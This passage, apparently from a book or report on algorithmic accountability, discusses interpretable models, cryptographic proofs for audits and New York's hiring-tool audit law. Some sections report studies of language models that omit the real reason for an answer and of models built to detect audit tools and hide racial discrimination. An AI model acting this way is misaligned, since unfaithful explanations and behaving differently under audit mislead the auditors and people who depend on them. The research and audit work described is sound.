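By these standards, simple kinds of model are not always interpretable. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its training method is well understood, but nobody can hold a linear model with 10,000 inputs in mind. The weights can also mislead. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

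Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she discusses a set of rules fitted to the Broward County records from the COMPAS dispute. The rules predict rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

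Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and prior offences, complicated models often predict little better than simple ones, so a court may lose no accuracy by insisting on a readable model. A readable model also lets a defendant check whether the court has counted the right number of offences. Secrecy makes such mistakes hard to notice, and the companies that sell complex models have a commercial reason to prefer them.

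The case for readable models is strong for decisions like these, but it does not show that such models are fair. The rules for Broward County treat young men worse than young women with the same record, although everyone can see that and argue about it. No model simple enough for a person to work through by hand can hold a conversation or summarise a medical file. Lipton also warns against giving up accuracy just to satisfy people who distrust new methods. If a complex model diagnosed a disease much better than a readable one, choosing the readable one would harm patients.

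### Explanations that are plausible and wrong

For complex models, developers often offer a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a decision after the model has made it but does not show the full calculation. It may be a list of the most influential inputs, a heat map over an image, a few similar past cases or a paragraph of text.

An explanation of a model's decision can be wrong because the process that produces it need not be the process that made the decision. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another wrote explanations. Training rewarded the second model for explaining moves as human players would, whether or not its explanations matched how the first model chose them. People also give misleading explanations, as when a college says it rejected applicants for lacking "leadership" but the real reason was their race. Rudin adds that a simplified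 explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace the model.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often language models leave out the real reason when they explain an answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. They looked at cases where a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, which is good evidence that the hint had affected it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for their answers.

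The strength of this experiment is that the researchers knew what had changed the answer. Its percentages don't show how often models misstate their reasons in ordinary use, because the hints were artificial and both models date from early 2025. The models wrote their reasoning before they answered, when it could still influence the result. There is even less reason to assume that an explanation requested afterwards is accurate, because it can't have influenced the decision.

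Developers could also mislead auditors on purpose. LIME and SHAP are two popular tools that explain a model by changing its inputs many times and recording how its output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race on real records but detected the tools' artificial inputs and ignored race when processing them. The tools then attributed the decisions to harmless characteristics. Volkswagen had similarly programmed cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their emissions during them.

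An auditor should treat an explanation as a claim to test. If a bank says that missed payments lowered a customer's limit, the auditor can check by comparing the limits set for two realistic applications that differ only in whether they include the missed payments.

### Inside large models by late 2026

White-box access also lets researchers check what a language model writes about itself against what happens inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

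Much of that work assumed that each neuron, a model's basic unit of calculation, mixes several unrelated concepts, so researchers needed special tools to separate them. Two publications challenge this assumption. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable as they are. He estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if one counts their positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

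If this holds for other models, auditors will be able to look inside them with simpler tools. In Lipton's terms, large models would become more decomposable but not simulatable. An auditor who knew what each neuron does would still have to work out how enormous numbers of them combine to reject an applicant.

Auditors can already use interpretability methods to test a specific suspicion. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic prompts produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. They also located patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex. When they neutralised those patterns, the gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. This is strong evidence that the models' representation of race and sex caused most of the bias in those tests.

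Failing to find a problem inside a model is much weaker evidence than finding one. A model may represent race in a form that the auditor didn't look for, or may disadvantage women by penalising career breaks without representing sex at all. In exercises where auditors searched for models' hidden objectives, tools for looking inside the models helped some auditors and misled others. No interpretability method yet lets an auditor certify that a large model has no harmful tendencies.

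### From understanding to correction

Understanding a model sometimes reveals what is wrong with it. Lipton describes a study by Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. The model rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them had survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld from patients with asthma the care that had kept such patients alive. Someone with medical knowledge who understood how the model worked could have seen the danger.

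Even a full explanation of the health algorithm's cost predictions would not have included the separate records of illness that exposed its bias. A perfect explanation of one person's decision is limited in the same way because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, discrimination shows up only in a comparison between people. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of a career break still doesn't know how many women and men the same rule excluded.

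A wrong may continue even when people know about it. Americans can get their credit reports free every year and check them for mistakes. Yet the New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission finding that 5% of consumers had errors in their reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. Some of those people had probably never looked. Others may have tried to get an error corrected, a process the writer Cathy O'Neil describes as painfully slow.

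Ananny and Crawford argue that disclosure loses its purpose when nobody has the power to act on it, and may only make the public more cynical. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make the same point in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". Bovens's definition of accountability leads to a similar conclusion, because releasing information to the public doesn't oblige any particular forum to examine it.

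Defenders of transparency can accept all this and still argue that disclosure is necessary for accountability, though not sufficient. Bovens agrees that open government is a prerequisite for accountability, since a forum can't judge what it doesn't know about. Some information does have to reach the forum, but not everyone has to see everything, as the earlier example of the bank and the tribunal shows. Public disclosure can also put pressure on the forum. New York's regulator opened its inquiry into the Apple Card only after customers had compared their credit limits in public.

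Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, raises a different worry, that disclosure may make decisions worse. Experts who have to give reasons the public can follow may start acting only on such reasons, and lose much of the benefit of their expertise. This is a risk for a social worker who senses that a family is in trouble but can't fully say why. It is a weaker reason to keep a scoring formula secret, because publishing the formula does not change how it calculates a score.

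### Where an audit fits

Auditors can often produce evidence with very little transparency. Without seeing any code, outsiders found that face analysis software worked better for some groups than others and that Facebook's job ads reached some groups more than others. This kind of audit can find a wrong without relying on the first two premises of the argument from disclosure.

Audit evidence may still fall short of what a forum needs. Cen and Alur note that intent is a factor in culpability under much of US law, and a system's outputs alone can't prove intent. A court may have to order the company to hand over its emails and design documents, and the audit gives the court a reason to do so.

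An audit doesn't create a forum, though. The consultancy that audits a hiring tool can judge the tool, but it usually has no power over the employer and no right to an answer. An audit can still have value when the company chose to have it. Bovens accepts that an actor can volunteer to explain itself, and gives voluntary audits as an example. But someone must then be able to question the company about the results, and the company must stand to lose something if its answers are poor.

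Suppose an audit finds that the screening tool advances women at 0.7 times the rate of men. If the employer files the report away, it has learned something but is no more accountable. If it publishes the report on its website, the finding is transparent, and a journalist may ask about it. If it has to send the report to a regulator that can question its managers and order it to stop using the tool, the managers will have to explain why they kept it.

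## What software checks can and cannot establish

A regulator who questions managers about a hiring tool depends on the records they kept. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to design decision software so that outsiders can check what it did without trusting the operator. Their main example is the US State Department's visa lottery, which awarded 50,000 permanent residence visas a year when they wrote in 2017. The department grouped applicants into six regions, put each group in random order and took a set number from the top of each list.

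Some applicants suspected that the US government was favouring its friends. Winners could face reprisals from people who took a win as a sign that they secretly worked for American agencies. The department couldn't dispel these suspicions by publishing everything, because applicants wanted privacy and nobody could reproduce the random order afterwards.

### A visa lottery that outsiders can check

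The redesigned lottery relies on two cryptographic tools. One is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The department runs a file, such as its lottery program, and a secret key through a public mathematical function that produces a short code. It publishes the code, which reveals nothing about the file. When the department later releases the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published code. If the department has changed even one character of the program, the codes won't match, and finding a different file and key that produce the same code would take an unrealistic amount of computing.

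The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he has good reason to believe her, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Many proofs about software also rely on random tests. The prover turns a calculation into equations, and the checker tests them at random points, where a false claim would almost certainly fail.

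In a slightly simplified version of the design, the lottery has four steps:

1. Before anyone applies, the department publishes commitments to its program and to a secret random number.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to the full list of applications.
3. Independent organisations then draw a second random number in public. The program combines the two numbers into a "seed", from which it calculates the order of every list.
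4. The department announces the winners, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program produces exactly these winners from the committed applications and the seed.

Suppose the department's secret number is 4,817 and the public draw gives 6,250. The program adds them and keeps the last four digits, so the seed is 1,067. If the department could choose its number after the draw, it could get any seed it liked. To get 3,000, for example, it would choose 6,750. The commitment prevents this. The people who run the draw can't choose the seed either, because they don't know the department's number. The department could still refuse to complete the process if it disliked the result, but everyone would notice, and a court could assume the worst.

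The proof shows that the department fixed its rule before it knew who would apply, used the same rule for everyone and did not control the random choices. Kroll and colleagues call this "procedural regularity". An applicant can check the proof without seeing anyone else's application.

### Proving which model gave an answer

The same tools could help an employer that rents a language model and can't tell whether the provider has changed it. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, points out that providers could save money by secretly using a smaller model. A provider could publish a commitment to the model's parameters and attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it.

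The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that a server generated 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in 94.55 milliseconds. Proving that computation with zkGPT on the same machine took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM was the first system to handle a language model as large as 13 billion parameters, and it needed just under 15 minutes for a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

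Anthropic's FlashProve has since produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. At the speed given in *Sable* (2026), proving 1,024 tokens takes just under ten seconds on one data-centre chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process a prompt. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, rated such proofs as still needing research and found that none of the four vendors it studied sold them. It described working demonstrations only for small models, which understates what FlashProve can do. Even so, a provider would have little reason to spend this much computing time proving every answer.

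Spot checks take less computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. However, its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and they include some of the model's parameters, which a company may want to keep secret.

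Song also points out that most of these systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while real servers use rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers, in which case an honest provider can't produce a proof. Song's own design checks random samples of what the server actually calculated. At its default settings, it doesn't guarantee catching a provider that skips just under half of the work. Song argues that this is enough to catch common forms of cheating, because a provider that switches to a cheaper model gets nearly all of the calculation wrong. Lowering the share that a provider could skip to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even at the default settings, one version of the proof took 450 seconds to produce for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, though an ordinary processor could check it in about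 10 milliseconds.

Developers can also prove facts about training. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an earlier framework, ZKAudit, that lets outsiders check secret training data for purposes such as finding copyrighted material. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. In each test, which covered 512 tokens, generating the proof took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds and checking it took less than half a second.

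### Proving that a model meets a fairness measure

A company could prove that its secret model selects similar shares of two groups by proving the model's decision on each person in a test set and comparing the totals, but this is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 343,000 seconds, about four days, for one such scheme on a network with only 62,000 parameters.

FairZK assesses a model's fairness from its parameters and a few summary facts, such as the average difference between the groups on each input, rather than from individual decisions. If a model adds three points for each year of experience, and the men who apply average two more years than the women, the men's average score will be six points higher, whoever the individual applicants are. FairZK extends this reasoning to neural networks, although for these it can calculate only an upper limit on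 the gap between groups. It proved the limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

The result applies only to people who fit the summary facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking these from census statistics, but the people who apply for a nursing job may differ a lot from the general population. The method also covers only simple networks that make yes-or-no decisions, and does not yet work on networks as large as modern language models. Proofs based on a test set have a different weakness, because a model can pass on data its developer already knows and fail on new data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found six of nine published schemes at least partly exposed to this and recommends testing on fresh, independent data.

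### A proved rule can still be wrong

The first results of the 2012 visa lottery were wrong because of programming errors and lax management. If an error was already in the program when the department committed to it, a proof would only have shown that the department applied the faulty program to everyone. Kroll and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to compare the committed program with the statute. This is difficult when a law is vague, as many intentionally are, because a program has to be exact.

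A program can also follow its specification and still be unjust. Kroll and colleagues suggest that software could calculate each decision twice, once with the applicant's sex reversed, and prove that the result was the same. The screening tool that marks applicants down for career breaks would always pass this test because it doesn't use sex, but it advances a smaller share of women than of men. The maker of the health algorithm could likewise have proved that the algorithm used the same cost formula for every patient.

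Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. But if the proof lets everyone verify that an employer followed its published rule, critics can concentrate on whether the rule is fair.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, rules out an auditing program that could examine any other program and determine whether it discriminates.

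No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it discriminates. If one could, we could take any program, P, and write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then rejects all women. The new program would discriminate only if P eventually finished, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can work that out for every possible program. The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

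Despite the theorem, people can prove things about particular programs, or about restricted classes of programs written to make proof possible. Engineers have verified aircraft software and the core of an operating system this way. If a housing office ranks applicants by a short points formula, an auditor can prove that an extra year of residence never lowers anyone's score.

Neural networks are hard to check mainly because they have too many possible inputs to test and too many interacting parameters to reason about easily. Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle, because a network usually performs a fixed number of steps and so is certain to finish.

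Kroll and colleagues conclude that developers should design software from the start so that it can be checked. They cite Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Leading automated tools missed it because the flaw's structure differed slightly from what they were designed to detect.

### Correct calculations from false data

An official could cheat in the redesigned visa lottery by adding fake applications before committing to the list. If one won, the official could give the place to a friend. The proof would still be valid, because the department would have applied its rule correctly to a false list. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ruling out extra entries is harder than proving the draw was fair, and suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting.

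An employer could similarly prove that it had calculated its impact ratio correctly from records it had altered. Requiring it to publish a commitment every month would help a little, because it couldn't later remove an embarrassing month or rewrite old decisions. But it could still enter false information in the first place.

Language models bring in outside information when they search the web or use other software. Song explicitly says that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that this information is true. A provider could therefore prove that the right model answered a question about a voting deadline, even if the model had copied the wrong date from a website.

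### People and procedures around the model

Programmers manage complexity through abstraction, which means treating a component as a set of inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that this habit causes mistakes when the goal is fairness. They described five errors, which they called traps:

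- framing: developers model the algorithm but leave out the people and institutions that help determine the result
- portability: they reuse a system in a setting where it no longer fits
- formalism: they treat a mathematical formula as the whole meaning of fairness, although people dispute that meaning and it depends on context
- ripple effect: they overlook how new software changes the behaviour of the people around it
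- solutionism: they assume that the best answer must involve technology

A vendor would make the framing error if it proved that its scores treated men and women alike and then called the hiring process fair. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how much of the process happens outside the model. Developers choose and clean the data beforehand, and candidates may afterwards face tests, technical interviews and a meeting with a manager. Staff at Barcelona's employment agency kept no record of their search terms, so even a perfect proof about the platform's ranking would have left out part of the selection.

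A valid proof could cause harm by changing how people use a tool. Recruiters who know that a vendor has certified its scores may stop reading applications from people who score badly. The tool would then have more influence over who gets hired, even though the proof would still be correct.

Organisations can let software check some of these steps, for instance by making recruiters record why they overruled a score. The software could then prove that nobody had changed the record, but not that a recruiter had given the real reason.

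### Why most audit tools measure performance

Most auditors use much simpler tools than cryptographic proofs. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools, counting checklists and guides as well as software, and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. About 190 of the tools help auditors set or manage standards, and about 120 measure a system's performance. Only about 45 help people discover harms, about 14 help them press for change, and two help auditors communicate their results.

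Ojewale and colleagues explain that the neglected stages had the fewest resources and were the least understood. These stages also require knowledge of a particular setting and cooperation with the people affected. The same fairness software can calculate selection rates for a bank or an employer, but someone has to find benefits claimants and earn their trust to learn how a benefits system harms them. Money is probably another reason, since large companies built many of the most popular tools for measuring performance and have less reason to pay for software that helps people campaign against their products.

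The survey may overstate the shortage because it relied mainly on searches in English and ended in September 2023. Campaigners also get a lot done with mailing lists and spreadsheets, which are not sold as audit tools.

Auditors needed help with ordinary data work too. One government auditor said that "90% of the work" was finding out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and how to combine them. The researchers found no tools designed for this. A journalist who built custom programs to collect data from websites said the programs kept breaking.

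Some newer tools help with the neglected stages. AI agents can search models for problems that nobody has specified, and the AI Watchman project asks language models the same questions every week, which could reveal a new problem early. But the proof systems of 2025 and 2026 are mainly tools for evaluation, and so is the software that the auditing company Eticas built for New York City's hiring law.

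### Automating New York's bias tests

New York's yearly bias audits are based on impact ratios, which are easy to automate. Eticas built a program, ITACA_144, to calculate them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work at Eticas, say it costs a fraction of a manual audit, though they sell the software and give no prices. Their account also shows that someone has to make many decisions before the program can start.

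An auditor has to choose which records to use because the law did not specify the data. The breakdown of applicants in some published audits led Galdon Clavell and González Sendino to suspect that the data came from outside the city. They recommend using only records from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. A program can enforce those limits once someone has set them, but the choice of records could change the audit's result.

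An auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite, women of two or more races are 1.83% of the city's population and men of two or more races are 1.57%. If applicants matched the population, two auditors could use the same software and follow the rule but differ on whether to include these applicants. One who divided applicants by both race and sex could leave out both groups, while one who divided them only by race would have to include them, because together they make up 3.4%.

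Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the 2% exclusion. Their concern is reasonable, since the smallest groups may be among the most exposed to bias. But a ratio based on five applicants would mean very little, so it would be better to publish the counts for small groups.

Choosing a measure also requires judgement. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand why the law uses impact ratios, which an employer can calculate without knowing who would have done the job well. But because the ratios ignore how well people would have done the job, equal ratios don't show that the tool judges people accurately. Deciding whether a gap is acceptable requires knowledge of the job and the alternatives, which isn't in the table of selections.

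Someone has to check that the records are real. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say their clients have generally been committed to compliance, but note that auditors rely on data the clients provide. They suggest that regulators choose a small share of audited systems for full examination and run each one with its developers and auditors to see whether the data match.

### The case for software checks

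Defenders of automated checks can concede these limits but argue that human auditors face most of them too. A consultant can also receive false data, choose a poor measure or ignore what recruiters do. Software at least performs the same calculation every time, so if a company disputes an impact ratio, both sides can run the same program on the same records to find where they disagree.

Software can also answer questions that a human auditor can't. Facchini, for instance, could not be sure that the same model had answered in both audits of GPT-4.1, but proofs tied to a published commitment would have shown whether it had. Even without proofs, an employer could recalculate its selection rates every night. It would need to correct for the repeated tests, or its staff would soon learn to ignore the results because of false alarms.

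Kroll and colleagues warn that people may assume a computer's decisions are fair or objective when they are not. People could make the same mistake about an audit done by a computer. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a tool that measures how accurately software predicts "criminality" from people's data. A good accuracy score could make the product look respectable without anyone asking whether it should exist. This is one form of audit washing, the use of a weak audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system.

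Automated checks are cheap, so a regulator could require them of every employer and save its staff for the full examinations that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose. If the regulator examined a random 5% of audited systems each year, an employer that falsified its records every year would have about a 40% chance of being examined within ten years.

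## What audits required by law have shown

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers have had to commission yearly bias audits of their hiring tools. The evidence so far is discouraging. Researchers have found few published audits, and many of these leave out information readers need to judge the tool.

### How Local Law 144 works

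The city council passed the law in late 2021 and left the detailed rules and the enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). An employer or employment agency filling jobs in the city has to take four steps:

1. It decides whether the law covers its tool. The software must use machine learning, statistics or something similar to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.
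2. It hires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor then works out impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.
3. It publishes a summary of the results on its website.
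4. It tells candidates that it uses such a tool and what the tool assesses.

Local Law 144 does not forbid any audit result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 for Black applicants and still legally use the tool under this law, although the figure might help someone sue under other discrimination laws. An employer that skips the audit or the notice faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

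Publicity was supposed to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to press vendors for better ones. But applicants have little power to respond this way. The notice must explain how to ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer only has to provide one if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. The law places no duties on vendors, partly because most are outside the city's jurisdiction.

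The measure for scoring tools can also miss disparities in which applicants get interviews. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

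### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. The students searched 391 employers' websites and recruitment pages, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, may believe the law doesn't cover the one it uses, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted its report somewhere the students didn't look. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether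 a missing document is a breach because they don't know whether the law applies.

Outsiders can't tell whether an employer needs an audit just by identifying its software, because the requirement depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two employers rent the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions and an interview 40%, and the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, although the tool may have the same bias at both, and applicants have no way to find out the weights.

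The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. One employer in the study published an audit and argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell students, so it offers little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only after applying. But their difficulties suggest that ordinary applicants rarely see these documents. They often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Of the documents they thought might be audit reports, only 31% were.

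### Good results with missing numbers

The results that employers did publish looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so these ratios came from 13 distinct reports.

One possible reason is that employers with bad results kept them private. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. If each tool counts as one violation, the fines for withholding its audit come to at most $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio could expose the employer to a much larger discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with this explanation but can't prove it.

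Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection in *Auditing the Audits*, with 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024. Most ratios were again above 0.8, but 53% of the audits had at least one below it, which is possible because each audit contains many ratios. Two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and their 14 combinations make 23 ratios, and at least three equal 1 because the most selected group in each set is compared with itself. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 46% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Some low ratios may therefore reflect chance in small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women.

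A larger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

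*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit if it selected them all. In the earlier example, where 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced, the women's impact ratio was 0.8. If another 20 applicants did not give their sex and all were women, the women's selection rate could range from 40/120 to 60/120, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.

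For 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test, the lower limit was below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the same missing applicants can't belong to every group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools have a problem. But a published ratio above 0.8 is weak reassurance when the auditor doesn't know which groups many of the applicants belonged to.

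Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, whatever the real tool does, so such an audit can't reveal bias in the tool.

Auditors may also pool real data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some results. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Pooled figures can hide low ratios at particular employers, as the pymetrics records showed.

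More than half the audits reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

### What auditors said about the work

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Their accounts help explain why the reports are so poor. The employer has to obtain the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to release it, citing trade secrets or a non-disclosure agreement. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get enough data.

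Auditors who do get data have a lot of freedom in how they use it. One said that the city's guidance hardly mentions how to choose records, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors said they would never do this, but a reader of the published summary couldn't tell if someone had.

Another auditor said that some clients shared little data at first and gave full access once the early results showed a problem. If clients supply more data only after a bad result, they can bias the audit towards passing the tool, because the extra data can overturn a failure that was due to chance but not a pass that was.

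When clients had no record of applicants' race or sex, some auditors guessed from names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. An impact ratio based on that guess would be a poor measure of how the actual applicants fared. Other clients argued that they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect data on race or sex, but not collecting it doesn't prevent bias, just as leaving nationality out of Amsterdam's welfare model did not make it fair.

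The interviewees also disagreed about who could be an auditor. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the employer. Many interviewees liked the law's aim but agreed that the law was not an effective way to audit hiring tools. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool.

### The state audits the city

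In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DCWP had relied mainly on complaints, but few people complained. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

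DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Some of the possible violations may not have been actual ones, and a company could have more than one, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the gap between the two reviews is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

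The review also could not have detected employers that had ignored the law completely, because DCWP chose the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and every company on those lists had published something.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. For example, it agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

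Null compliance means that a missing audit doesn't prove an employer broke the law. The small number of proven breaches therefore doesn't show that employers are complying, especially when most complaints never reach the agency.

Enforcement may become tougher. DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine planned to focus on enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. None of these changes makes any audit result unlawful, and DCWP also has other priorities, including pricing and subscriptions.

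DCWP could learn much more than researchers have by asking a random sample of large employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores. It could then estimate how many employers without a published audit should have one. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power.

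### DNA software that met the standard

More detailed requirements don't always produce better audits. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied a technical standard for testing software that US forensic laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples, such as a swab from a shoe that several people have touched. An analyst estimates how many people contributed DNA to the sample, and the software calculates a likelihood ratio:

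likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. It does not mean the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1.

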